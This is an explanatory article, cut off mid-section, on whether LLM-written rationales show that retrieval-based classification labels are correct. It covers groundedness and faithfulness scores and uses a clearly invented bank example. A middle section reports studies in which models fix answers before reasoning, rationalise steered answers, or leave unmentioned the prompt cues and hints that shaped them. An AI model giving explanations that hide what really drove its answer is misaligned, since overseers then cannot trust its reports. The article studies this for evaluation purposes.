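# Whether an LLM's Written Rationale Shows That Its Retrieval-Based Classification Is Right

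## Labels, retrieved evidence and rationales: what is being asked

Retrieval-based classification uses a search step and a large language model (LLM) to assign each item a label from a fixed set. The system retrieves material that seems relevant to the item, adds it to the model's prompt and asks for one label. Banks have tried the method on customer messages, and linguists have tried it on gaps in databases of the world's languages. Developers often also ask for a rationale, a short text in which the model justifies its label. A rationale that reads well can lead people to trust the label. Whether they should is an empirical question, and it is easy to get wrong because "a good rationale" can mean several things.

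*From MTEB to MTOB* (Kornilov and Shavrina, 2024) calls the task Retrieval Augmented Classification because its model picks a value from a closed set, whereas most retrieval systems answer open-ended questions. *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the task as returning one prediction *ŷ* from a closed set of labels *Y* for an input text *x*.

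### From message to label

Suppose a bank sorts customer messages into "billing", "fraud" and a few other labels. (The bank, its messages and all its numbers are made up.) A customer writes that her statement shows a charge from a shop she has never visited.

The system searches a store of past messages that bank staff have already labelled. Typically, it turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content lie close together, and returns the messages nearest to the new one. These retrieved messages are called neighbours. Here there are five, four labelled "billing" and one labelled "fraud".

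A program then assembles the prompt. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) gives a very simple template. It starts with an instruction that lists the classes, followed by each example text with its class, and ends with the new text and a blank for its class. The five neighbours in the bank's prompt are the retrieved evidence for this message. The model returns the label "billing" and the rationale "four of the five similar messages were billing". When instructed to, the model also returns a stated confidence, which expresses in words or numbers how likely the label is to be right.

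The model's label is wrong. The bank's fraud team investigates the charge and records the message as "fraud", which becomes the gold label, the one used to score predictions. Yet the rationale contains nothing false. Four of the five messages were billing, as anyone with the prompt can check, and that count supports the model's label.

Following the majority of neighbours was also a reasonable argument. In *Beyond the Vote*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) use the term "label consensus" for the share of neighbours that have the most common label, which is four fifths in the bank's case. On 19 datasets of tabular records, they gave four LLMs the same eight labelled neighbours that they gave to a simple distance-weighted vote. The vote narrowly had the highest mean accuracy (85.50% against 85.26% for the best LLM when the search covered all the training data). Where five to seven of the eight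 neighbours agreed, the vote beat all four LLMs on average. Where the neighbours split four to four, three of the LLMs beat the vote, the best of them by 3.60 percentage points. The study used tables rather than messages and didn't ask for rationales, but the result suggests that following a clear majority is usually sound, although it led the bank's model to the wrong label.

Such exceptions are presumably common where two labels are similar. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) addresses text classifiers that retrieve similar labels together and cannot tell them apart. "Billing" and "fraud" would be such a pair, since both kinds of message mention charges, cards and statements.

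### What the search can fetch

Labelled neighbours are one of the two main forms of retrieved evidence. *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses them to fill in missing entries in URIEL+, a database of 4,555 languages and 800 yes-or-no features, such as whether a language marks the present tense. In this database, 87% of the entries are empty. For each language and feature, the prompt lists five related languages and five spoken nearby, with their values for the feature where known, and a tally of these votes. It can also list up to five known features of the language itself that tend to occur with the one being predicted. The model must return a rationale of at most two sentences, then a 0 or a 1, then a confidence of low, medium or high. Under the instructions, a few close neighbours may outweigh a larger but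 weaker group, so the model can depart from the vote.

The other main form is the reference passage. For Grambank, a database of 195 grammatical features in more than 2,000 languages, human coders read grammar books and fill in a questionnaire. Hus and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *A RAG Approach for Typological Database Completion*, had an OpenAI model do the coding for five languages with few written resources. For each feature, they used Grambank's question (such as "Are there definite or specific articles?") to retrieve the most similar pages from the grammar books, then gave the model those pages and the coding rules. For Southern Jinghpaw, the model got 17 of 195 features right without any pages and 117 with ten pages.

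A page of a grammar has no label, so the model has to infer one from the prose. Its rationale will then rest on what a source states, whereas the bank's rationale rests on what happened in similar cases. A source's statement is sometimes stronger evidence, but a passage can be on topic without settling the label. Kornilov and Shavrina annotated 700 paragraphs from 14 grammars, chosen because a keyword search ranked them highest for word order. About 42% described the order of some elements without stating the basic order of subject, object and verb, and under 19% gave information that established that basic order or at least narrowed it down. A model could accurately quote a paragraph from the 42% and still have no basis for its label.

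Some systems retrieve the labels themselves instead of neighbours or passages. *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration* (Walshe, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which each label comes with a description of about 50 words. The system ranks the labels by similarity to the text and asks the model about one at a time, yes or no, until the model accepts one. On Banking77, a public set of bank-customer queries in 77 categories, a prompt containing all the descriptions at once scored 4.0 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and false labels. Asking about the labels one at a time raised the score to 68.3. When the system stopped after five rejected labels and left the message unlabelled, it scored 73.4 on the 88.7% of messages it labelled. Accepting some predictions and withholding the rest is called selective prediction, and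 it is the main practical reason for wanting to know whether rationales indicate that a label is correct.

Wu and colleagues also retrieve label descriptions and add written rules for telling confusable labels apart. A rule that unrecognised charges count as fraud might have prevented the invented bank's mistake, and four similar messages could not provide such a rule.

### Correct, reliable, calibrated

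A single prediction is correct if *ŷ* matches the gold label. The reliability of a kind of prediction is how often predictions of that kind are correct. At the invented bank, "billing" predictions made on a four-to-one vote might be correct nine times in ten, but the one for the customer with the strange charge would still be wrong.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. When a well-calibrated model states 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. If a model states its confidence in words, there is no number to match, so one can only check whether accuracy rises with each confidence tier. Wang, Ng and colleagues found that it did for Llama-3.1-70B, which was right on 180 test cases 64.3% of the time at low confidence, 96.2% at medium and 100% at high. The high tier held about 73 predictions, so its perfect score is encouraging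 but does not guarantee that every high-confidence prediction will be right. The score also concerns only the confidence field, and a system could have informative confidence but uninformative rationales, or the reverse.

All of these measures depend on the gold label, which is a human coder's judgement. Grambank's coders enter 0 for articles when an otherwise thorough grammar never mentions a definite article and its examples show none, and a question mark when the grammar is not detailed enough. Of the 952 gold codes that Hus and Anastasopoulos scored against, 239 were question marks. A "wrong" answer here is one that differs from the coder's, which usually, but not always, means that it is also wrong about the language.

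### Four meanings of a good rationale

Someone who praises a rationale may have any of four properties in mind.

Groundedness is how far the retrieved evidence supports the claims in the rationale. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) includes typical instructions for an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. The judge gives a response 0, 1 or 2 according to how well the cited background supports it. Some measures are less strict. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) counts a quoted span as grounded if the exact words occur in the source, even if they are irrelevant to the conclusion.

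Label consistency means that the rationale argues for the label the model gave. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, made an early distinction between this and groundedness, which they called factuality. They tested InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on E-SNLI, where the model must classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its explanations were consistent with its answers 98.8% of the time, and the answers were right 62.0% of the time. Current models are far better, but label consistency still cannot identify the wrong answers when nearly every answer has it.

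Plausibility is how convincing the rationale seems to a reader. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, states that a plausible explanation need not be correct. Plausibility also varies with the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical explanation whose technical vocabulary convinces a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Researchers often score plausibility by comparing the model's explanation with one that a human wrote. If the human was explaining the gold label, that label influences the score, and any link between plausibility and correctness would come partly from the scoring method.

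A rationale is faithful if it reports what actually led the model to its label. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by inserting something into the input and checking whether the decision changes. The explanation should mention the insertion if and only if the decision changed. A similar check at the bank would relabel three of the "billing" neighbours as "fraud". If the model still answered "billing", the four-to-one count was probably not what led it to that label. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead measures whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour, and reports that they raised the accuracy of those predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The behaviour being predicted includes the model's mistakes, and Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise note that a wrong prediction can come with a perfectly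 faithful account of the bad reasoning behind it.

Suppose the fraud team reopens the case and changes the gold label to "billing". The prediction goes from wrong to right. The rationale, prompt, model and reader have not changed, so groundedness, label consistency, plausibility and faithfulness keep their values. None of the four depends on the gold label by definition, but they may still correlate with correctness in practice, which would make them useful evidence of it.

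### The reverse case

The invented bank receives another message, from a customer whose streaming service has charged him twice in one month. The search returns three neighbours labelled "billing" and two labelled "fraud". The model correctly answers "billing", the gold label, but gives the false rationale that "all five similar messages were billing". The rationale is still consistent with the label, and a reader who does not count the neighbours may well find it convincing.

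The appendix to the paper by Wang, Ng and colleagues contains real examples of both cases. For Northern Amis, a language of Taiwan, Llama-3.1-70B correctly predicted the value 0 for a feature of plural marking, but its rationale dismissed the language's own related features as weak evidence when the prompt had listed none. For Garo, the model wrongly predicted implosive consonants, on the grounds that the closest neighbours had them. None of the five annotators marked that rationale as flawed, although, according to the paper's analysis, it overstated how close those neighbours were. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), on LLM agents that answer from stored conversations, also notes that an answer can match the reference but include extra claims that the conversation does not support.

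### The question

Single cases like these prove only that a good rationale and a right label can come apart. They leave open how often that happens, and so the question has to concern rates. Among predictions from one system, are those with better rationales correct more often, and by how much? With a yes-or-no score for the rationale, the quantity of interest is the difference

P(correct | good rationale) − P(correct | poor rationale),

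and "good" has to name one of the four properties, since the answer may differ for each.

The restriction to one system matters because comparing models can help someone choose a model, but it can't help the bank decide which of today's labels to check. On a synthetic question-answering test, Ye and Durrett found that GPT-3 was right 46.8% of the time and gave factual explanations 59.2% of the time. The stronger text-davinci-002 did better on both, at 86.0% and 91.6%.

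The size of the difference in accuracy matters too, but even a large difference can leave most errors unfound. Suppose the invented bank's system makes 1,000 predictions. Of these, 900 have grounded rationales, and 810 of the 900 (90%) are correct. The other 100 have ungrounded rationales, and 60 of them (60%) are correct. This 30-point gap is a real signal, and staff who reviewed only the ungrounded cases would find errors at four times the rate for grounded ones. But they would miss the 90 wrong labels that have grounded rationales, out of 130 wrong labels in total.

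In systems that use neighbours, a rationale that only ever reports the neighbours' vote cannot predict correctness any better than the vote does, and the bank can count votes without a language model. In the 60 cases that Wang, Ng and colleagues examined closely, no rationale brought in an outside fact about the language. Any information a rationale adds about the label presumably comes from which evidence the model selects, omits or misreports, and from where it hedges.

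## How a model comes to write a good rationale for a wrong label

How a rationale relates to its label depends partly on which of the two the model writes first. Let *x* be the item, *E* the retrieved evidence, *y* the label the model gives and *r* its rationale. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. If the prompt asks for the label first, the probability of a particular label and rationale is

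p(y | x, E) × p(r | y, x, E).

If the prompt asks for the rationale first, the probability is

p(r | x, E) × p(y | r, x, E).

In the label-first order, the model writes its rationale after the label is fixed. Once the invented bank's model has written "billing", it naturally continues with a case for billing. The gold label does not appear in p(r | y, x, E), so the model can defend a wrong label as well as a right one, as long as the evidence holds enough material for it. For the customer with the strange charge, four of the five neighbours supported "billing". If the model had written "fraud" instead, it could have cited the fifth neighbour and the shop she had never visited. Both rationales would have been grounded and consistent with their labels.

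Writing the rationale first, as Wang, Ng and colleagues did for URIEL+, allows the text to influence the label but doesn't guarantee that it will. The model still has the message *x* and its neighbours *E*, so it can give the label it would have given without the rationale. In the extreme case, p(y | r, x, E) equals p(y | x, E) for every *r*, and the text has no effect. The model may also favour a label internally before it writes the first word of the rationale, then write the text to support that label (post-hoc rationalisation). The finished text would look the same whether or not this happened, so testing for it means looking inside the model or interfering with what it writes.

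### Answers fixed before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did both in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (a chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer). They tested five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) on four yes-or-no tasks: spotting anachronisms, checking logical deductions, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and judging whether a social act is acceptable.

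The researchers ended their prompt with "Let's think step by step:" and recorded the model's activations (the numbers its layers pass along) at that final colon, before it had written anything. For each task, they took 500 training questions, averaged the activations separately for those the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. They then scored 500 new questions by how closely the activations for each question pointed in that direction.

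The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a random question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than a random one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For anachronisms and social acts, the AUC was at least 0.988 in all five models. It was 0.808 to 0.961 for sport but only 0.688 to 0.878 for logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%. These models seem to settle on an answer early when they can answer without reasoning, and to work out harder questions as they write. Choosing a label is presumably one of the easier cases when a clear majority of neighbours support it.

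A model can still change an early answer if the reasoning that follows argues against it. Cox and colleagues found that the models could often reach the same answer without their written reasoning. When they replaced it with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead inserted a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers on anachronisms and 10% to 38% on social acts.

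The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of the "yes minus no" direction to the activations at every step of writing, to push a correct answer towards the opposite one. This flipped more than half of the answers, and equally large pushes in unrelated directions flipped fewer. The reasoning often changed to suit the new answer. One model, pushed to approve of "telling on people", equated it with whistleblowing and called it commendable. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. Another model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

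In a sample of 200 steered wrong answers, an LLM judge found a false premise in 155, a conclusion that did not follow in 148, and both faults in 108. It found neither in five, which Cox and colleagues attributed to mistakes by the judge. These faults may well be less common in ordinary errors, because strong steering also made some of the text incoherent and the judge had been told that every answer was wrong.

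A more important reason not to expect such rates in retrieval-based classification is that neighbours only make a label likely, so the bank's model could produce a rationale for its wrong label without inventing a premise or skipping a step. By contrast, if the premises state that limes are the cheapest, no sound argument leads to the answer that they are not, and a model pushed to that answer has to do one or the other.

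Steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed that answer directly rather than an earlier decision. Cox and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to deliberate before answering. Its answers were much harder to predict in advance on every task except anachronisms, and steering had little effect. The researchers suggest that such models make more of their decisions during the chain of thought.

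There was evidence before these experiments that explanations can leave out the real cause of an answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023) put misleading cues into prompts, such as worked examples in which the right option was always "(A)". The cues shifted the models' answers, but the explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the cue. Reasoning models have the same weakness. Cox and colleagues report that Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints into reasoning tests and found that models disclosed using a hint in under 20% of samples. At the bank, the order in which a system lists the neighbours could be such a cue. The model might favour the label at the top of the list and then write a rationale about the count.

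### When the neighbours supply the label

If a model does not get its label from its rationale, it may get it from the neighbours. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, tested how far LLMs behave like a simple vote. For each text, they retrieved between 1 and 30 similar labelled examples and gave them to three LLMs, to a majority vote and to logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. They measured agreement between two sets of labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical labels. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini with ten examples.

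| Dataset | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of GPT-4o-mini | Kappa between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| News Category | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| SST-2 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Implicit Prompts | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| SemEval-2019 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| AuTexTification | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

On AG News, the LLM gave nearly the same labels as the vote. On Implicit Prompts and AuTexTification, the two were about equally accurate but often labeled individual texts differently, so similar accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model is voting.

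Narnoli and Surdeanu attribute the differences to how relevant the examples are. One of them marked the examples for 50 texts per dataset as relevant or not. Average relevance correlated with kappa across the six datasets, at 0.73 for ten examples and 0.80 for twenty. Six datasets are few for a correlation, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that relevance is the cause. Their explanation is still plausible, since the LLM follows relevant examples but can fall back on what it learned in training when the examples are poor, which a vote cannot do.

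They did not examine rationales, so what follows is an inference. Suppose that the bank's model in effect takes a vote among the neighbours and then writes its rationale separately. The label with the most neighbours also has the most evidence to cite, so the model can support it with true facts even when it is wrong. The model has less to cite when it departs from the vote, even if it does so because of information that the neighbours lack. In such a system, the groundedness of a rationale might mainly indicate whether the model followed the majority.

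Wang (2026) describes a similar arrangement in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, a position paper on LLMs that account for human choices. Accurate predictions show that a model can predict choices, and plausible rationales show that it can generate rationales. Showing that it can explain a choice is a third claim, which requires evidence that its account tracks whatever produced the choice. Predictions and rationales can't supply that evidence by themselves, because a system that predicts the choice with one component and then writes the rationale with a separate one could do equally well on both.

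Wang suggests comparing a model's explanations of its own choices with explanations written afterwards for the same choices. The bank could give a second model the message, the neighbours and the label "billing", and ask it for a rationale. If the second rationale is as good as the first, the quality of the first is not evidence of how the first model reached its label. This comparison does not show whether good rationales accompany right labels more often than poor rationales do.

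### Altering the rationale, or just asking for one

A more direct test of whether the label depends on the rationale is to replace *r* with a corrupted version and see whether *y* changes. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, ran a version of this test on 400 questions that require several facts. They gave a DeepSeek model the evidence, a proposed answer and a rationale, and asked for a final answer and a verdict on whether the proposed answer was supported. They varied only the rationale, which was absent, original, harmlessly reworded, corrupted with a wrong name or date, or altered to imply a different answer.

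Replacing the original rationale with a corrupted one changed 2% to 30% of final answers, depending on the dataset and the kind of corruption. It changed 34% to 55% of verdicts on whether the answer was supported, while harmless rewording changed at most 4%. Leaving the rationale out changed answer accuracy by at most one percentage point. The large effect on verdicts came partly from an instruction to check the rationale. When the prompt asked only whether the answer was supported, corrupted rationales changed 10% to 22% of verdicts.

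The proposed answer may have anchored the model. When Zhang and Wu removed it on one 100-question dataset, corrupted rationales changed 13% to 22% of answers and 50% to 60% of verdicts. In another test on that dataset, the model judged the answer and the rationale separately. When the rationale contained a wrong name or date, the model still accepted the answer as supported in 90% of cases, but accepted the answer and rationale together in only 12%. A low support score can therefore result from a bad rationale even when the answer is good.

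The SciFact test comes closest to classification, since the model must decide whether evidence supports or refutes a scientific claim. Corrupted rationales changed 34% to 45% of those labels. But in all these tests, the model received a rationale that had been written in an earlier call. The results show how a model uses a rationale it is given, and it may treat a rationale differently while writing it.

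A model's final answer can also leave out something its reasoning included. Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, built prompts for a protein model, BioReason-Pro, in which one source described a different protein from the others. In 53 of these prompts, the model's reasoning cited the odd source, and in 23 of those it also spelled out the function that the source implied. The final list of functions omitted that function in all 53. The omission was reasonable, since the other sources indicated different functions, but nobody could have predicted the final list from the reasoning alone.

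The same paper shows that merely asking for a rationale can change the label. Cell2Sentence-Scale 27B names a cell's type from a list of up to 1,000 of its genes, ordered by how active they are. Fang and colleagues gave it 2,000 cells under two prompts, one with an extra line asking for the genes that supported the label. The model wrote the label first under both prompts, so the rationale could not have influenced it. But the wording of the label changed for 30.5% of cells, and the cell type itself changed for 18.2%. Accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.41, as 140 right labels became wrong and 57 wrong ones became right. For lung cells, however, accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.34.

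The request for a rationale is part of the prompt, so it affects p(y | x, E) before the model writes any *r*. A bank that measures accuracy without rationales and then turns them on may be running a different classifier from the one it tested.

### Unfaithful but still informative

A rationale that is unfaithful, meaning it does not report what led to the label, can still help us judge whether the label is right. How informative it is depends on how often labels with such rationales are correct. The rationale and the label's correctness can be correlated because they share a cause, even if neither affects the other.

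Suppose the bank's model labels 1,000 messages by vote and writes every rationale afterwards, so no rationale influences a label or reports the vote. Half of the messages are clear. The model labels 90% of these correctly, and 80% of their rationales are grounded. The other half are vague. The model labels 60% of these correctly, and 20% of their rationales are grounded, because it tends to fill in details that the customer left out. Within each half, a label is equally likely to be right whether or not its rationale is grounded.

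Of the 500 grounded rationales, 400 are for clear messages, 360 of them labeled correctly, and 100 are for vague messages, 60 of them labeled correctly. That is 420 correct labels, or 84%. The 500 ungrounded rationales come with 330 correct labels, or 66%, of which 90 are for clear messages and 240 for vague ones. The bank could use this 18-point difference even though every rationale is unfaithful. But if it could already tell clear messages from vague ones, the rationales would add no information. The difference could also disappear if the model stopped filling in details for vague messages, even if its labels stayed the same.

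Some unfaithful text is uninformative. Fang and colleagues examined BioReason, a model that predicts diseases from DNA and text about genes. Its reasoning starts by stating which DNA base has replaced which. On 145 test questions, one version of the model always stated that C had replaced T, even after the researchers shuffled the DNA. This was correct for 7.2% of the 111 questions about a single replaced base. Because the statement never varied, it could not distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. The same version named the correct disease for 84.7% of all 1,449 questions in the dataset, so a false statement did not indicate a wrong label either.

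Fang and colleagues checked how many of the first five genes in each of the cell-type model's rationales were markers of the cell's true type, meaning genes that are distinctly more active in that type than in others. The share was 35.2% when the model's label was right and 13.4% when it was wrong. A rationale that defends a wrong cell type is likely to cite few markers of the right one, but counting those markers requires already knowing the true type.

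A fairer check is to count markers of the type the model predicted, which anyone with a reference list can do. By this count, 35.4% of the cited genes are markers for right labels, compared with 24.2% for the 452 wrong labels that named a type in the reference data. This gap of 11.2 points may have little to do with the model's choice of genes. Five genes drawn at random from the cell's list would be markers of the predicted type 20.6% of the time for right labels and 9.9% for wrong ones, a gap of 10.7 points, because cells with right labels had more of these markers to cite.

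The result was different when the prompt listed the possible cell types. The shares were 33.6% for right labels and 14.9% for 622 wrong ones, a gap of 18.7 points, compared with 12.2 for random draws. The model's selection of genes thus added about 6.5 points to the gap that the gene list alone would produce.

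## How groundedness and rationale quality are scored

Checking by hand whether the evidence supports every claim in a rationale is slow, so researchers and companies mostly use automatic scores. The scores that need the least computation come from looking up a cited source in a list, and those that need the most come from another language model's rating. Each score compares some combination of the rationale *r*, the retrieved evidence *E* and the predicted label *ŷ*. None uses the item's gold label, so a rationale for a wrong label can get the highest score.

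Suppose the invented bank's program now adds a one-line tally above the neighbours, much as the URIEL+ prompt does. For the customer with the strange charge, the tally is "four of the five similar messages were billing". The model copies that line as its rationale, cites the four messages and gives the wrong label. For the customer whose streaming service charged him twice, the tally is "three of the five similar messages were billing". The model writes "all five similar messages were billing", cites all five and gives the right label. A score that indicated correctness in this pair would be higher for the second customer.

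### Citations and shared words

The simplest scores are based only on which sources the model cites. In *EvidenT*, Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that answers Bloomberg employees' questions from company documents. They gave each answer two yes-or-no scores, one for whether every cited link was among the retrieved documents and one for whether at least one cited link was among the sources that experts had marked as sufficient for that question. When Llama-3.3-70B added citations as it wrote, 18% of its answers cited a link that the system had not retrieved, and 73% cited at least one source from the experts' list. The researchers call the second score groundedness, but it doesn't involve checking any claim in the answer.

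Both of the bank's rationales pass the link check, because every message they cite exists. The check cannot detect when a model cites a real document that doesn't contain the claim, which Kabra and colleagues call citation drift. The second customer's rationale has a similar fault, because it cites five messages, two of which staff had labelled "fraud".

Word overlap compares the texts themselves. The score is the share of the rationale's words that also occur in the evidence:

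coverage = Σₜ min(count of *t* in *r*, count of *t* in *E*) / number of words in *r*,

where the sum runs over each distinct word *t*. A stricter version counts runs of several words instead of single ones. For Llama-3.3-70B's ordinary answers, coverage was 0.887 for single words but 0.436 for runs of five.

The first customer's rationale repeats the tally exactly, so its coverage is 1 whether measured by single words or by five-word runs. The second rationale shares five of its six words with its tally (0.83) and one of its two five-word runs (0.5).

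Kabra and colleagues also use the five-word score to filter the passages that a model extracts before it answers. The program keeps a passage if it scores above 0.7 and trims it to the matching part if it scores lower. If nothing matches, the program searches the other retrieved documents for the passage and corrects the link. Trimming the second customer's rationale this way would leave "five similar messages were billing", which is still false. The researchers designed the filter for passages copied word for word and say it is not meant for heavily paraphrased text. Word overlap can give a true paraphrase a low score and a false sentence a high one if the sentence changes only one word of the source. Even the first customer's true count might have scored badly without the tally line, because the messages themselves might not contain the words "four" or "similar".

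### Embedding similarity

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that the search step compares, can also match a claim to evidence that uses different words. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, score answers from a system of three LLM agents with

support = (1/|S|) × Σₛ 1{ max over *c* in *C* of cos(*f*(*s*), *f*(*c*)) ≥ 0.65 }.

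Here *S* is the set of sentences in the answer, *C* is the set of chunks of evidence, and *f* turns a text into a list of numbers, treated as a vector. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program finds the chunk most similar to each sentence, counts the sentence as supported if their cosine is at least 0.65, and reports the share of supported sentences.

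The first customer's rationale is one sentence, identical to the tally, so its support is 1. The second can be worked out by hand using plain word counts for *f*. The rationale has six words, the tally has eight, and they share five, so the cosine is 5/√(6 × 8), or about 0.72. That is above the threshold, so this rationale's support is also 1, although "all" contradicts "three of". Li and colleagues acknowledge that embedding similarity can miss both entailment and numerical correctness.

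How much this matters depends on the errors in the data. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set thresholds on embedding scores to guarantee a chosen detection rate. This worked with no false alarms on artificially produced false answers, but on three benchmarks of real LLM errors the false-alarm rates were 100% (on HaluEval), 88% and 50%. Yet *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.941 for cosine similarity on HaluEval's question-answering data, well above the 0.748 of an entailment model. The paper attributes this to false answers so unlike the correct ones that surface similarity can separate them. The two results are not directly comparable, since AUC covers every threshold and a false-alarm rate describes only one, but they are a reason not to judge the method by a single figure.

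### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *EvidenceRL* (2026), a paper on training models to stay consistent with evidence, turns these estimates into a grounding score. A prediction counts as grounded if it scores above 0.5, contradicted if it scores below −0.5, and weak if it scores in between.

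This method can distinguish the bank's two rationales because the first tally implies the first rationale, while the second tally contradicts the second. But the first rationale, which passes, is for the wrong label. *EvidenceRL* calls this outcome, a wrong answer with strong grounding, a "Grounded Error". It calls the other, a right answer that the evidence contradicts, a "Lucky Guess".

Some systems apply entailment to a whole chain of reasoning. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), a segment of text counts as supported if a complete tree of entailment links connects it to the given context, possibly through other segments. The paper states that it does not claim a supported segment is factually correct.

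Entailment models often have trouble with claims that combine several pieces of evidence. For example, no single neighbour implies that four of the five were labelled "billing", so a program that compares the rationale with one neighbour at a time may mark a correct count as unsupported. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, found a related failure when they tested how well scorers match sentences to their source passages. On answers that combine several passages, an entailment model picked a correct passage for 58.5% of sentences, compared with 77.5% for word overlap.

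### LLM judges with a rubric

Li and colleagues also used an LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, as a judge. They gave it a question, an answer and the recorded evidence, and asked it to score from 0 to 1 how well the evidence supported the answer, without answering the question from its own knowledge. On ten runs, its scores correlated only moderately (0.43) with the embedding score above. In a separate test of correctness, the model compared 30 finished answers with reference answers and accepted 12.

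*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) separates the two even more sharply. It deletes, replaces or falsifies sentences in the evidence, and its judges score only how well a fact-checking model uses the altered evidence. A model that sensibly follows a falsified sentence could score highly even though its verdict is wrong.

On the 0-to-2 scale described earlier, a competent judge would give the first customer's rationale a 2 and the second customer's a 0. Both scores would be accurate about support, but the rationale for the wrong label would score higher than the rationale for the right one.

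LLM judges also make mistakes about whether a sentence is supported, and they can agree with each other when they are wrong. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 mark 160 sentences as supported or not. The two models agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.83) but only moderately with human annotators (about 0.47). In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) got better agreement with experts, at 0.69 to 0.75 for three OpenAI models. Three earlier rounds of human annotation probably helped, because the team used them to drop or merge categories on which the experts disagreed.

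### Groundedness averaged over steps

Shao and colleagues studied agents that search several times before answering. Such an agent leaves a trace, a record of its reasoning steps, searches and results. In trace *i*, each reasoning step *t* gets a value *G*ᵢₜ of 1 if the retrieved evidence supports its factual content and 0 if not. The reasoning quality index (RQI) of a trace with *T* reasoning steps is the average,

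RQIᵢ = (1/*T*) × Σₜ *G*ᵢₜ,

and an agent's index is the mean over all its traces.

The researchers also split the index by the state of the evidence. They give the evidence at each step one point for being clear and one for being sufficient, so its state *k* is 0, 1 or 2. Then

RQIᵢ = Σₖ (share of steps in state *k*) × (share of those steps that are grounded).

Suppose an agent has good evidence for four of its ten steps. It grounds three of those four and one of the other six. If we merge the two poorer evidence states for simplicity, its index is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.4. Separating the two terms shows that the agent uses good evidence fairly well but often lacks it.

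The highest index, only 0.27, belonged to an ordinary Qwen model with a few examples in its prompt, although several agents trained to search gave better answers. Whether an agent had good evidence was a better indicator of correctness than the index. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without supporting evidence.

An average over steps depends on what kinds of step an agent writes. Plans for the next search scored below 0.2 for every agent, while steps that summarised findings scored as high as 0.63 for one agent, so an agent could raise its index by writing fewer plans. The average also gives decisive and trivial steps equal weight. At the bank, the model might write that the new message mentions a charge, that all five neighbours do too, and that four of the five were labelled "billing". All three steps are grounded,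 so the index is 1. The model's mistake is to conclude from these facts that the new message is also "billing". The score doesn't reflect this mistake because the conclusion adds no fact about the neighbours that could be checked.

### Five scores for a flood-damage classifier

The scores so far mostly come from question-answering systems. *Training-free retrieval-augmented generation with reinforced reasoning for flood damage nowcasting* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) developed scores for a classifier that uses neighbours. The classifier labels squares of land in Harris County, Texas, as having low, medium or high damage from Hurricane Harvey. Its prompt describes the square being classified and up to three labelled squares within a kilometre, each with a rationale that a model wrote after being told the right label.

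Their label-reasoning alignment (LRA) measures label consistency:

LRA = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ 1{ φ(*r*ᵢ) = *ŷ*ᵢ }.

*N* is the number of test items, and φ is a simple program that extracts a label from the rationale, checking the concluding statement first. If the program cannot find a clear label, the item counts as a mismatch. Both of the bank's rationales support "billing", the label the model gave, so both score 1.

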